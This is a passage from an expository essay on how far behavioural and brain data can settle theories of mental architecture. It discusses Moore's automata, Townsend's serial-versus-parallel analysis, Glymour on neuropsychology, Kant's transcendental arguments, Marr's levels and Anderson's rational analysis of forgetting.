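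A change of vocabulary needs an additional check, because a system described in new terms may still be organised in the old way. *Questioning Foundations* gives the example of a network that William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen trained in 1991 to judge logical arguments. They took its success as evidence that logical reasoning might not need rules, but hadn't examined how the network worked. When Istvan Berkeley and his colleagues examined another network trained on the same problem, they found that its internal units represented standard rules of logic.

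### When brain data change the components

Researchers have redrawn a scheme when brain damage impaired one ability but spared another that the scheme had assigned to the same component. The clearest example is the patient KF, whose test scores were a reason to change how the scheme routed information into long-term memory and to separate verbal from visual storage. Researchers did not use the location of his injury in that argument.

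Location matters if researchers also assume that a component occupies a particular part of the brain. *Lesions that do or do not impair digit span* examined 816 stroke survivors, 222 of whom had poor digit spans. Of these 222, 199 had damage to one or more of five small regions in the left hemisphere. But even complete damage to one or more of these regions did not consistently cause a lasting impairment, so they may not be where the loop is located.

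The loop could still be a single component, because several regions might carry it out together. Some patients may also have recovered by using other parts of the brain, or may have had a different organisation before the stroke. Researchers would have to give up subtractivity if these patients had developed new components, and universality if their organisation had differed from the start.

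## How far can behavioural data settle which scheme is true?

The three groups who tested working memory together accepted the same results and kept their different schemes. Better experiments may yet show which scheme is right, but there may also be a limit to what behavioural data can decide. McCormick gives a reason to expect such a limit, the division of labour problem. A system's inputs and outputs don't settle how it divides up the work of turning one into the other. An Intel chip, an AMD chip and a Macintosh chip can all run the same program while dividing the work very differently. Someone who sees only the keyboard and the screen could describe what the program does without knowing which chip is running it.

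Psychologists can look to neuroscience for help, but McCormick warns that a scheme that follows the human brain too closely won't explain how anything without a human brain could think, which functionalism was meant to do. A scheme loose enough to cover brains, computers and aliens may be too abstract to describe how any of them works. A particular system can still have a right answer, since each chip in his example does divide the work in one way rather than another, but it is hard to tell which way from the outside.

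### Two saucers

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore asked what an observer can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. Take the Coke machine with a clerk behind the panel, who keeps the first 50 cents in a saucer. Suppose he has two saucers and uses them in turn. The machine now has four states instead of two:

| State | 50 cents | $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing paid, left saucer next | No output; coin goes in left saucer | Coke; same state |
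| 50 cents in left saucer | Coke; right saucer next | Coke and 50 cents change; right saucer next |
| Nothing paid, right saucer next | No output; coin goes in right saucer | Coke; same state |
| 50 cents in right saucer | Coke; left saucer next | Coke and 50 cents change; left saucer next |

No sequence of coins will reveal the second saucer, because the customer gets the same drinks and change whichever saucer the clerk uses. Experiments of this kind can identify a machine only up to *behavioural equivalence*. An observer can use them to find the smallest machine that behaves in the right way, here the one with two states, but they can't show whether the real machine has extra states that make no difference to its outputs.

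Even the smallest machine may be out of reach if the observer doesn't know how many states to allow for. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* reports that no algorithm can identify every machine whose number of states is unknown, although a large share of such machines can be identified. Just as one machine shut down after its third Coke, another might shut down after its thousandth, and a customer who has bought 999 can't tell whether it will. Knowing a limit on the number of states removes this problem. If two machines with at most four states each ever behave differently, some sequence of seven coins will show the difference. An observer who can reset the machine therefore needs to try only the 128 possible sequences of seven.

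People can't be reset, and Moore proved that this matters. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes his theorem that there is a machine in which an experiment can distinguish any two states, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. Here is a machine of this sort, with a lamp and two buttons:

| State | Lamp | After the red button | After the blue button |
|---|---|---|---|
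| 1 | Off | Go to 4 | Go to 3 |
| 2 | Off | Go to 1 | Go to 3 |
| 3 | Off | Go to 4 | Go to 4 |
| 4 | On | Go to 2 | Go to 2 |

Suppose the machine starts in state 1. The observer sees that the lamp is off, which leaves states 1, 2 and 3. If she presses red, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, so she can never find out which of them the machine started in. If she presses blue, she can never tell state 1 from state 2. She could solve the problem with two identical machines by pressing red on one and blue on the other. Psychologists do something similar when they give different tests to different people, but they have to assume that those people have the same organisation.

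Response times can also help show which scheme is true. If the clerk takes longer to reach the right-hand saucer, every second Coke bought with two coins will arrive late, and a customer who timed enough purchases could infer that something inside alternates. Psychologists value response times because they add an output that Moore's observer didn't have, although two different procedures can also produce the same times.

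### One at a time or all at once?

Sternberg found that response times rose in a straight line with the number of digits held in memory, and inferred that people compare a test digit with the remembered digits one after another. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, argues that psychologists kept making this inference long after mathematical work had shown it was unreliable.

Suppose someone compares the test digit with two remembered digits, A and B, and starts both comparisons at the same time. Each takes 100 milliseconds on average, and its duration is *exponential*, meaning the comparison is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has been running. While both are running, either could finish, so the first finishes after 50 milliseconds on average. The other is then no nearer to finishing than when it began, so it takes another 100 milliseconds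 on average.

Now suppose someone else makes one comparison at a time, in random order. The first takes 50 milliseconds on average and the second takes 100, again with exponential durations. Both people need 150 milliseconds on average, but the match goes further than that. The probability density for A finishing at time *a* and B at a later time *b* is

parallel: (1/100)e^(−a/100) × (1/100)e^(−b/100)

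serial: 1/2 × (1/50)e^(−a/50) × (1/100)e^(−(b−a)/100)

Both come to (1/100)² × e^(−(a+b)/100). The same holds if B finishes first. So even an observer who could record the exact moment each comparison finished couldn't tell these two people apart.

It is fair to object that this serial model is contrived, because nothing explains why the second comparison should take twice as long as the first. In the serial model that psychologists usually have in mind, every comparison takes the same time on average. If that time is 38 milliseconds, as Sternberg estimated, the two kinds of parallel search in this table give different results:

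| Digits in memory | One at a time | All at once, each at full speed | All at once, sharing a fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 57 ms | 76 ms |
| 4 | 152 ms | 79 ms | 152 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 93 ms | 228 ms |

If all *n* comparisons run at once at full speed, the average time to finish them is 38 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) milliseconds. This time rises more and more slowly as *n* grows, so Sternberg could reject the scheme because his line was straight. But if the comparisons share a fixed capacity, each of four digits is compared at a quarter of full speed, and when one comparison finishes, the others divide up its share. One comparison then finishes every 38 milliseconds on average, however many are running, so the total time rises in the same straight line as in a serial search.

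Townsend concludes that when response time rises in a straight line with the number of items, this is evidence of limited capacity, but not of whether the search is serial or parallel. A flat line is better evidence of parallel search, because a serial search can hardly avoid taking longer when there are more items. He notes that some researchers, including Treisman, defended serial search as the simpler explanation, but he doubts that it always is. With practice, some searches become almost as fast for many items as for few. Practice would only have to raise the capacity of a parallel search, whereas a serial searcher would have to switch to a different kind of search.

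He prefers methods that make the two kinds of search predict different results. One of them extends Sternberg's additive factors. Suppose a person has to recognise two letters, and the experimenter can dim either of them. A bright letter takes 100 milliseconds to recognise and a dim one takes 150:

| How the person works | Both bright | One dim | Both dim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter at a time | 200 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms |
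| Both at once, answering when both are done | 100 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Both at once, answering when either is done | 100 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |

Dimming both letters slows the response by exactly twice as much as dimming one if the person recognises the letters serially. If the person recognises them in parallel, dimming both slows the response by less than twice as much when the person waits for both letters, and by more than twice as much when the person answers as soon as either is recognised. Response times vary from trial to trial, which makes this pattern harder to see, but Townsend reports proofs that it still holds when the parallel processes are independent.

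The method can therefore separate whole classes of scheme that a straight line can't. It also assumes that dimming one letter slows the recognition of that letter only. If the letters share capacity, a dim letter might take some from the bright one. Townsend accepts that every such test needs assumptions and recommends using several tests that need different ones.

### Pictures or descriptions?

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson applied a similar argument to the debate about mental images. People take longer to recognise a letter the further it is tilted, as if they were turning a picture of it in their heads. Some researchers took such results as evidence that people store something like pictures. Others thought people store *propositions*, structured descriptions such as "a vertical line with a loop at the top right".

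Anderson pointed out that behaviour never tests a form of storage alone. It tests a form of storage together with the processes that use it, and a theorist who changes one can adjust the other to compensate. Suppose a code *f* turns every image into its own description, so that one can also get back from the description to the image. If an image theory has an operation *R* that turns an image by one degree, the theorist can define an operation on descriptions:

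R* = translate the description into an image, apply R, and translate the result back

Suppose R turns an image by one small step and f converts an image into a description. The matching operation on descriptions is then R* = f ∘ R ∘ f⁻¹. After sixty steps, the description still matches the turned image. If each R* also takes as long as each R, the two theories predict the same answers and the same times. Anderson concluded that behavioural data couldn't be used to settle whether the mind uses images or propositions, though he allowed that physiological evidence might.

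Pylyshyn replied the following year that this kind of mimicry was too easy to be interesting. The description theory makes the right predictions only because it copies the image theory step by step. Nothing in the description theory requires it to turn a letter one degree at a time, and it could just as well add 60 degrees to every angle in a single sum. He wanted strong equivalence, with the same basic operations also explaining other tasks.

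This makes mimicry much harder. A theorist who may give any operation any duration can fit one experiment easily, but will have trouble fitting twenty with the same durations. It doesn't settle the question in favour of images, though. A computer can redraw a picture at a new angle without passing through the angles in between, so an image theorist also has to explain why people don't. Pylyshyn, a critic of mental pictures, stressed this point.

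### What a complete set of patients would show

The philosopher Clark Glymour put the question about brain damage in its most favourable form. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, treats a scheme as a *directed graph*, a set of points joined by arrows. Some points are inputs, some are outputs, and those in between are components. A capacity is the ability to get from certain inputs to a certain output, such as from a heard word to saying it. He then assumes that

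1. the arrows never form a loop;
2. a person either has a capacity or lacks it;
3. all healthy people have the same graph;
4. damage removes points or arrows and never adds any;
5. an output is absent unless something activates it;
6. a capacity fails if damage breaks any path that normally connects its inputs to its output;
7. every possible pattern of damage eventually turns up in some patient.

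The last assumption is very generous to neuropsychologists. Even so, they could never be certain that no new kind of patient would appear. Glymour therefore asks only for a method that eventually reaches the right graph and stays with it, even if nobody knows when that has happened.

One of his abstract examples has two inputs, two outputs and four capacities. We can think of them as things people do with words:

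| | Say it | Write it |
|---|---|---|
| Heard word | Repeat | Take dictation |
| Written word | Read aloud | Copy |

In the *one-hub scheme*, both inputs feed a single component, the hub, which feeds both outputs. The *extra-link scheme* adds a direct connection from hearing to speech, and repeating needs both this connection and the hub.

Now suppose a patient can't repeat words but can do everything else. The one-hub scheme can't explain her. Damage between hearing and the hub would also stop her taking dictation, damage between the hub and speech would also stop her reading aloud, and damage to the hub would stop all four tasks. The extra-link scheme can explain her as having lost only the extra link. Glymour's method chooses a graph that allows every kind of patient seen so far, provided that no other candidate allows all of them and fewer other kinds. It selects the one-hub scheme before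 this patient appears and the extra-link scheme afterwards. For his six candidate graphs, the method always ends up with the right one.

Some differences can't be detected even on these assumptions. For example, if the hub were two components in a row, with everything passing through both, the same kinds of patient would occur. Jeffrey and Daniel Bub suggested that researchers could recover the whole graph if every component had some capacity that depended specifically on it. Glymour thinks this is correct but "extraordinarily optimistic".

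In the second half of the paper he drops the assumption that damage destroys a component completely. Many theorists think of components as networks, and a damaged network may fail at demanding tasks while still managing easy ones. Suppose repeating words demands more of the hub than the other three tasks do. Mild damage to the hub will then stop a patient repeating words but leave the other three abilities intact. The one-hub scheme now allows exactly the same kinds of patient as the original extra-link scheme, so even a complete collection of patients can't distinguish between the two schemes.

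Glymour calls the search for components hopeless on these assumptions alone. But neuropsychologists could still rule out some graphs if they knew which tasks demand the most of each component, so he wants them to concentrate on finding out which tasks these are. Jeffrey Bub replied that scepticism about the whole field isn't warranted, and that the problem looks different under another account of what counts as relevant evidence.

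I think there is something to this reply, because Glymour's observer records only whether each patient passes or fails.

Scores and times give more information than that. In the one-hub scheme, mild damage to the hub that stops a patient repeating words should also make her a little slow or inaccurate at the other three tasks, because they all use the hub. A patient who has lost only the extra link should do those three tasks normally.

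### Finding a scheme that fits

Underdetermination means that too many schemes fit the data. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) describe a different obstacle: finding even one that fits may take too long. They imagine a scientist with an error-free list of situations and what a system did in each. She wants a description that fits the whole list, belongs to the class of explanations she is willing to consider, and is short enough to publish. For example, she might assume that people choose any option they value above some threshold, and look for the values and the threshold.

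The results are the same whether she wants to know what function the system computes or what procedure it uses:

| | Can some procedure always find a fitting explanation if there is one? | Can an efficient procedure do so? | Can an efficient procedure check a proposed explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on length | No | No | No |
| Limit on length | Yes | No | Yes |

A procedure is efficient, or *tractable*, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A procedure that needs 2ⁿ steps for *n* observations is intractable. With 100 observations, it would take about 10³⁰ steps, which is more than a trillion steps for every second the universe has existed.

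A limit on length helps because it leaves a finite number of descriptions, which the scientist could in principle try one by one. If each is a string of 40 zeros and ones, there are about a trillion, and a computer that checks a million a second will finish in 13 days. With strings of 80, it will need 38 billion years. Trying every description is the crudest method, but the theorem is that no efficient method works in general, given the standard but unproven assumption that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The problem stays hard even if the explanation has to fit only half of the data, or if the system is assumed to have few internal states and follow simple rules.

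This is a worst-case result. Rich and colleagues prove, for some of the languages in which one might state explanations, that no efficient procedure succeeds with *every* possible data set. This doesn't show that any particular piece of psychology is intractable. Sudoku is intractable in the same sense if the grid can be any size, but people still solve newspaper puzzles. Maxwell found that three primaries are enough without an astronomically large search. A psychologist who has already settled on the form of a model and only needs to estimate a threshold may also have an easy problem. Rich and colleagues answer that committing to a general type of architecture still leaves far too many possibilities to search, which is probably true of most of the schemes that psychologists argue about.

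The scientist in their model also receives her data passively. In 1978 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold showed that finding the smallest finite machine that fits a given list of inputs and outputs is intractable. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify such a machine efficiently if she can choose the inputs and receives a counterexample whenever she guesses wrong. Psychologists can choose their inputs, within limits. Rival research groups often try to find counterexamples to their theories, but nobody supplies them on request.

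Even an efficient check shows only that an explanation fits the data, and the one-hub and extra-link schemes could both pass it. Rich and colleagues advise against reducing research to a fixed procedure and want the field to tolerate many approaches. Many research groups can't search every possible explanation either, but they are less likely than one group to keep to the same few.

### Porcelain and mainframes

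The philosopher Daniel Dennett and many others have described cognitive science as *reverse engineering*, which means working out how something operates by studying the finished product. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue that the phrase covers two incompatible activities, which they illustrate with porcelain and computers.

Europeans imported Chinese porcelain for centuries before they could make their own. They tried glass, soapstone and animal bones, and in 1708 Johann Böttger, an alchemist in Saxony, produced true porcelain. Anyone with a promising recipe could compare the result with a Chinese cup for whiteness, translucency and other properties, and each further match was a reason to think the recipe was right.

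IBM's System/360 computers went on sale in 1965. By 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies had produced the first of their own series of machines that could run IBM's software. To succeed, these machines only had to give the same results as IBM's when running the same programs. One model, the ES-1040, had an internal logic that apparently came from no Western machine, and it combined features not found together in any single IBM model. Comparing its parts with IBM's would have been a poor way to test whether the copy worked.

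Guest and colleagues accuse many researchers of mixing the two. These researchers say the mind is a kind of computer, which implies that very different machinery could do the same job. But they also treat a high correlation between a model's activity and the brain's as evidence that the model works as the brain does, which is how one would test porcelain. Two identical laptops can show different things on their screens, and a laptop and a tiny single-board computer can play the same video.

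The engineers and potters also had help. The potters learned how porcelain was made from spies and a Jesuit missionary's letters. The Soviet engineers had licences and stolen information, and they knew a good deal about how people design computers. Nobody designed the mind, so there are no design plans for cognitive scientists to consult. Guest and colleagues conclude that cognitive scientists should give up reverse engineering and build theories instead.

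A high correlation with brain activity doesn't by itself establish a shared organisation. But the Soviet engineers wanted a replacement for IBM's machine, while psychologists want to know how an existing mind works. Measuring the circuits would help a lot in telling whether a closed case contained an IBM computer or an ES-1040, even though both run the same programs. So multiple realisation doesn't make the parts irrelevant to finding out which procedure a particular system follows. Correlations with brain activity are most useful when two rival schemes predict different ones.

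### Looking behind the panel

Neural evidence can separate schemes that behaviour can't, but only if researchers say what each scheme predicts about the brain. For the patient who can't repeat words, the location of the damage might help. If the other three tasks normally rely on a certain region, and her scans show that it is intact, the extra-link scheme becomes more likely. This assumes that the hub occupies that region and that the scans would reveal mild damage to it. McCormick's worry about following the brain too closely matters less here, because the researcher is using neural evidence to choose between two schemes that are defined without reference to the brain. Measurements of the eye's cones supported Helmholtz's theory in the same way.

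General facts about the brain can also rule out schemes before anyone runs an experiment. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people recognise things and answer simple questions in about half a second. That leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row. A scheme that needs thousands of steps must be wrong about people unless many of them can happen at once, however well it predicts people's answers. Such constraints are more reliable than appeals to simplicity, because the rival sides usually disagree about which scheme is simpler.

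Interventions inside a system give stronger evidence still. If someone reaches behind the panel of the Coke machine and removes the right-hand saucer, every second customer with two coins will have trouble, which the two-state scheme can't explain. Brain damage is an uncontrolled intervention of this kind, since nobody chose what to remove or measured the person beforehand. Experimenters can briefly disrupt part of a healthy brain with magnetic pulses and test the same person with and without them. This avoids the problem of recovery and reorganisation after an injury, but the pulses affect more than one small area, and a region may serve several components.

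Whether the scheme should include the second saucer depends on what the scheme is for. A customer who only wants to predict what the machine will sell her can leave it out and still be right every time, but a mechanic needs it to explain why every second sale fails.

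## Could one start instead from what any mind must be able to do?

An observer can't tell by putting coins in the Coke machine whether the clerk inside has one saucer or two. But she can know without watching the machine that it must keep some record of the first 50 cents, because otherwise nobody could buy a Coke with two coins. This follows from the task, so it is true of every machine that does it.

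Kant reasoned about minds in much the same way. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he started from the fact that people make judgements about objects and asked what any mind must have to make them. Philosophers now call this a *transcendental argument*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*, someone making such an argument starts from a fact that nobody disputes and claims that something else must be true for that fact to be possible.

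Suppose someone in a kitchen judges that the kettle is boiling. Kant's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. *Sensibility.* Thinking about the kettle didn't create it, so the kettle has to affect her. She needs some way of receiving sensations.
2. *Concepts.* A whistle and a patch of white tell her nothing about a kettle until she sorts them under general rules, such as "steam" and "boiling".
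3. *Synthesis.* The sensations arrive in pieces, one after another. She has to take them in, hold on to the earlier ones, and recognise that they all belong to one kettle.
4. *A unified subject.* If one person heard the whistle and another saw the steam, and they never spoke, neither could judge that the whistling thing was steaming. A single subject must have all the sensations and be able to think of them as its own.

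Kant thought that people are seldom aware of synthesis, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* notes. He also thought that judgements about objects rely on twelve basic concepts, the *categories*, which include substance and cause. He derived them from the logical forms of judgement. The form "if … then", for example, gives cause and effect. Basmaci (2024), in *Circumventing the Metaphysical Deduction*, calls this derivation one of the least convincing arguments in the book. Kant argues separately that the categories apply to objects, and Westphal, in *Kant’s Transcendental Deduction of the Categories*, defends that argument as valid and sound. Both could be right, since Kant might have shown that thinkers need *some* basic concepts without finding the correct list.

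The four steps are easier to accept as a list of capacities than as a list of components. The Coke machine must record the first coin, but the task doesn't determine how. Likewise, a mind may have to combine sensations, but that doesn't mean a single part does the combining. Kant, as McCormick reads him, made the stronger claim that his list of faculties is the only possible one, and that anything that divided up the work differently would not be a mind.

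### Human constraints and universal ones

McCormick distinguishes two kinds of constraint on how a mind works. A constraint is *dependently a priori* if it holds because of how a particular kind of mind happens to be built. It is *transcendentally a priori* if it holds for anything that can think about objects. Here is how some features of human minds divide up on his account of Kant:

| Feature | Must any thinker have it? |
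|---|---|
| A preference for faces at birth | No |
| A blind spot | No |
| Eyes that respond only to visible light | No |
| Sensations ordered in space and time | Perhaps not; Kant leaves this open |
| Some way of receiving sensations | Yes |
| The categories, such as cause | Yes |
| Treating objects as lasting over time | Yes |

An inborn feature need not be a necessary one. Infants prefer faces within minutes of birth, but a creature without this preference could presumably still learn to recognise faces and think about them. On McCormick's account, infants only later come to expect objects to persist, although every thinker needs this expectation according to Kant's argument. The order in which abilities appear therefore doesn't show which of them are necessary.

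The blind spot is the simplest case. The optic nerve leaves each human eye through a gap in the light-sensitive cells, but we can easily imagine an eye without that gap. McCormick makes the same point about visible light, since a creature might find its way by infrared or echoes instead.

Object permanence is a harder case. The best argument for its necessity comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who revived Kant's method in 1959. If everything stopped existing whenever people looked away, nobody could meet the same kettle twice, and it is hard to see how they could think of the world as containing kettles. But this shows only that a thinker must take *some* objects to last while nobody is looking. A mind in a world where one kettle in ten disappeared could still recognise the other nine. The infants who stare when a toy car fails to reappear seem to expect that physical objects in general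 don't just vanish, so the argument may support the weaker belief without supporting the one that the experiment tests.

### McCormick's charge

McCormick thinks the bottom-up method can't tell the two kinds of constraint apart. His argument has five steps:

1. Performance data record what a particular kind of system does.
2. Some of its features could have been different without its ceasing to be a mind, and others could not.
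3. Both kinds of feature turn up in the data in the same way. A preference for faces and an expectation about toy cars both appear as differences in where infants look.
4. So the data alone can't show which features any mind must have.
5. Kant's top-down reasoning can show it.

The first four steps are hard to fault, because observing how things are doesn't prove that they had to be that way. McCormick expects functionalists to answer that they can easily tell important features from unimportant ones, as anyone can with object permanence and the blind spot. He replies that many features are harder to sort. A good example is the focus of attention in Cowan's scheme, which holds three to five items. This limit might be an accident of the human brain, or perhaps any mind that combines information needs a small workspace to do it in. More experiments on people would measure the limit better but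 wouldn't settle which explanation is right.

A psychologist can fairly reply that she never asked what all minds must have in common, and McCormick himself says that the top-down and bottom-up methods address different questions. Functionalists who want their theory to cover Martians and computers as well as people can't give that reply, so they need some way to separate the details specific to humans from the rest.

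One way to test whether a feature is necessary is to look at other systems. Cameras have no blind spot, and neither do octopuses, whose nerve fibres leave from behind the light-sensitive cells. So performance data and anatomy can show that a feature isn't necessary, provided that the researcher studies more than one kind of system, but they can't show that it is. A survey of a thousand species of mammals, birds and fish would find a blind spot in all of them, because they inherited the same basic design of eye. A feature found in every system studied may be due to common ancestry or to similar solutions to similar problems, and an exception could still be found.

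But Kantians can dismiss the exceptions. If someone built a system that dealt well with its surroundings but treated nothing as lasting, a Kantian could say that it wasn't really making judgements about objects. That might be true, but if Kantians answer every counterexample this way, their claim about what minds must have becomes a decision about how to use the word "mind".

### Can anyone prove that there is no alternative?

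The fifth step of McCormick's argument needs the most support. To show that every thinker must have a certain feature, a philosopher has to rule out every alternative, including those that nobody has thought of. In the 1960s Stephan Körner argued that this is impossible. He was discussing sets of basic concepts, such as Kant's categories, and Crelier, in *Rearguing Transcendentally*, describes the three ways in which Körner thought someone might try to prove that only one set is possible:

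- *Compare the concepts with raw experience.* This fails because any description of experience already uses concepts to divide it up.
- *Compare them with other sets of concepts.* This concedes that other sets exist.
- *Examine them from the inside.* This can show how they work, but not that they are the only ones that could.

Kant didn't think he needed such a proof, because he took the mathematics and physics of his time to be beyond doubt. Physicists have since replaced Newton's theory and described space with a non-Euclidean geometry. Some philosophers have therefore held that Kant found only the concepts that Newtonian physics requires. Bovens, in *Can There Be More Than One Set of Categories?*, calls this view very influential.

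Eva Schaper replied to Körner in 1972 that his demand makes no sense. If people can't think outside their own basic concepts, they also can't ask whether a wholly different set exists. She compared this to translation, where one text can be a version of another only if both share certain general principles of meaning. Any alternative set of concepts that people can understand must share with their own the principles that make it intelligible, and philosophers can look for those principles.

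J. E. Malpas thought that Schaper had only moved the problem, because one can then ask whether her principles are themselves the only possible ones. She also has to find them by examining the concepts people already use, which is circular. Her reply is still useful against anyone who merely says that alien minds might be different in some unimaginable way. But people's inability to imagine an alternative may only show the limits of their imagination, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It also reports a related worry from Körner, that a philosopher might show what creatures like us must believe in order to think, rather than what thought in general requires. McCormick draws the same distinction, and it seems to be as much of a problem for Kant's method as for the bottom-up method.

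Barry Stroud made a different objection in 1968. Philosophers had hoped to refute sceptics with transcendental arguments, for example by showing that people could not think about objects outside the mind unless such objects existed. Stroud answered that people would only need to *believe* that they existed. Most philosophers accept that this defeats the more ambitious transcendental arguments, although Schüz disputes this in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*.

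Stroud's objection does less damage to a theory of the mind, because it can be enough for such a theory to show what thinkers have to believe. He allowed that thinking in one way may require thinking in another. But his objection does threaten conclusions about what a mind *is*. Kant's fourth step may require only that a mind represent its thoughts as belonging to one subject. Kant noticed this himself, in a footnote that Brook (2014) cites in *Kant and Cognitive Science*. Kant imagines one mind passing its states, together with its memory of them, to another, which passes them to a third, and so on. The last mind would remember the whole history as its own, though no single mind had lived through it.

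Some philosophers now treat transcendental arguments as inferences to the best explanation. On this reading, Kant's four requirements are the best available account of how judgement is possible, but someone may find a better one. This reading is much easier to defend, but it loses the advantage McCormick claimed for the method, since a best explanation need not be the only possible one.

Brook goes further and calls transcendental argument a major method of cognitive science, perhaps the major one. His example is a memory-search experiment like Sternberg's. Transcendental arguments and such experiments do both infer something hidden from something evident. But Sternberg's response times show at most how people search a list, not that every possible memory must search this way. Brook's comparison therefore fits the weaker reading of Kant, which leaves out the claim of necessity.

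### Was Kant a functionalist?

Several philosophers think Kant anticipated functionalism by almost two centuries. Wilfrid Sellars held that Kant treated the categories as concepts of functional roles in mental activity. Patricia Kitcher describes synthesis as a process that combines elements of several mental states into a new one, much as a mathematical function turns inputs into an output. Brook emphasises Kant's view that we can't know what the mind is made of. On this view, how a mind works doesn't even reveal whether it is simple or has parts, which is a stronger claim than multiple realisation.

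McCormick accepts the resemblance but thinks it superficial, because functionalists revise their schemes when the data change, while Kant's is fixed. Functionalists also define mental states by their causes and effects, whereas for Kant the mind's own processing produces the causal order of events. If so, causes can't be what makes that processing possible. Henry Allison raised a related problem for Kitcher, which is that Kant describes understanding as *spontaneous*, meaning it can start its activity without an outside prompt. Schlicht and Newen (2015), in *Kant and Cognitive Science Revisited*, add that functionalists usually assume a physical mechanism carries out each function. They doubt that every function Kant describes has such a mechanism.

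Chong-Fuk Lau's *transcendental functionalism* avoids several of these objections. In *Transcendental Concepts, Transcendental Truths and Objective Validity*, Lau (2015) argues that Kant's faculties are abstract functional structures rather than particular psychological mechanisms. Humans and other thinkers can realise these structures, much as a machine can carry out the table for selling Cokes. Every machine that follows the table exists in space and has causes, though the table doesn't. Lau can therefore keep causes out of Kant's abstract description while allowing them in the brain.

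This makes Kant a functionalist about *what* a description of the mind should contain, but not in the sense of holding that causal relations define mental states. He also arrives at that description in a way quite unlike the bottom-up method. McCormick's case is strongest on this point, and Lau's reading doesn't affect it.

Kant's scheme can still suggest what to look for, whether or not he was a functionalist. Brook notices that Treisman's account of how vision joins colour and shape has three stages that closely match Kant's three parts of synthesis, though she and her colleagues seem unaware of the match. Brook thinks cognitive scientists have neglected another kind of synthesis, which joins many objects into one overall experience. For example, someone reading a book is aware of the words, the page and the room together, which a theory of how people see a red circle doesn't yet explain.

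### Marr's levels

Researchers can start from a task without claiming that their conclusions hold for every possible mind. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr argued that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels:

- The *computational* level specifies what the system computes and why this is the right thing to compute.
- The level of *representation and algorithm* specifies how it encodes the information and by what steps it gets the result.
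- The level of *implementation* specifies the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Anna and Ben, who sorted cards in different ways, are the same at the computational level but use different algorithms. Marr's own example was a cash register. A shopper who buys nothing should pay nothing. The order in which the cashier enters the goods shouldn't affect the total, and neither should sorting them into piles and paying for each pile separately. A shopper who returns an item for a refund should have spent nothing on it overall. Marr pointed out that only addition satisfies these rules, which explains why the machine adds prices rather than multiplying them.

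This resembles one of Kant's arguments, because it derives what the machine must do from what the task requires. But it assumes how shops charge, and a shop that offers three items for the price of two breaks the rule about separate piles. Nobody can look up the rules for vision, and Marr relied partly on patients to decide what the task was. Elizabeth Warrington, who had worked with Shallice on KF, described people with damage on the right side of the brain who recognised objects only from familiar angles. Others, with damage on the left, couldn't name an object or explain its use but still perceived its shape. Marr concluded that vision can deliver a description of an object's shape without any knowledge of what the object is for. He made that description the main goal of his theory, so his top-down analysis began with a bottom-up inference from what patients could and couldn't do.

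### Rational analysis

John Anderson, who had argued in 1978 that behaviour can't settle whether people store images or descriptions, later looked for a way round the problem. If researchers can't easily identify the mind's mechanisms, they can at least study the problems that it has to solve. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), he called this *rational analysis*:

1. State the goal of the process.
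2. Describe the environment in which it normally works.
3. Assume as little as possible about its limits.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare this with what people do.
6. If they differ, revise the assumptions and try again.

The last step is risky because a theorist who may change the goal, the environment and the limits can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The method is therefore most convincing when someone has measured the environment independently. Marr's computational level is also an account of what a process is for, but Anderson adds the claim that people come close to the best solution, which gives him predictions to test.

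### How forgetting brings the methods together

Anderson applied his method to memory. He assumed that the goal is to retrieve what a person needs without wasting effort on the rest. It is then worth checking a memory only if

chance of needing it × benefit of having it > cost of checking it

If the benefit is 100 units and the cost is 5, people should stop at memories with less than a 5 per cent chance of being useful. To predict forgetting, one has to know how this chance changes with time. Here are two invented possibilities:

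| Days since last use | Chance halves each time the delay doubles | Chance halves every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 5% |
| 8 | 5% | 0.3% |

In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler measured this in newspaper headlines, in what adults say to children, and in Anderson's own email. For example, they checked how likely a word was to appear in a *New York Times* headline, given how long ago it had last appeared. In all three sources the chance dropped quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as in the middle column. People's forgetting follows a similar curve. This suggests that forgetting roughly tracks how likely people are to need the information, though a psychologist who had only the memory data might see it as a fault in memory.

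Anderson built this idea into ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition whose components came largely from performance data. In a simplified version of its equation, each use of a memory adds a strength of 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of days since that use. Suppose two people each study a foreign word twice, and take a test 16 days after the second time:

both study sessions on the same day: 1/√16 + 1/√16 = 0.50

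study sessions nine days apart: 1/√25 + 1/√16 = 0.45

The equation predicts that the person who studied twice on one day will remember the word slightly better, but after a delay this long, people usually do better if they spread out their study. In 2005 Philip Pavlik and Anderson used data from people learning Japanese vocabulary to correct the equation. In their version, the strength gained from practice fades faster if the memory is still strong at the time of practice.

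The headlines suggest why such a memory would be useful. Anderson and Schooler had found that a word that appears twice in quick succession is likely to drop out of the news soon, whereas one that appears on two widely separated days is more likely to return much later. The performance data had revealed a mistake in the scheme, and the analysis of the environment gave a reason for the correction, which might otherwise have seemed ad hoc.

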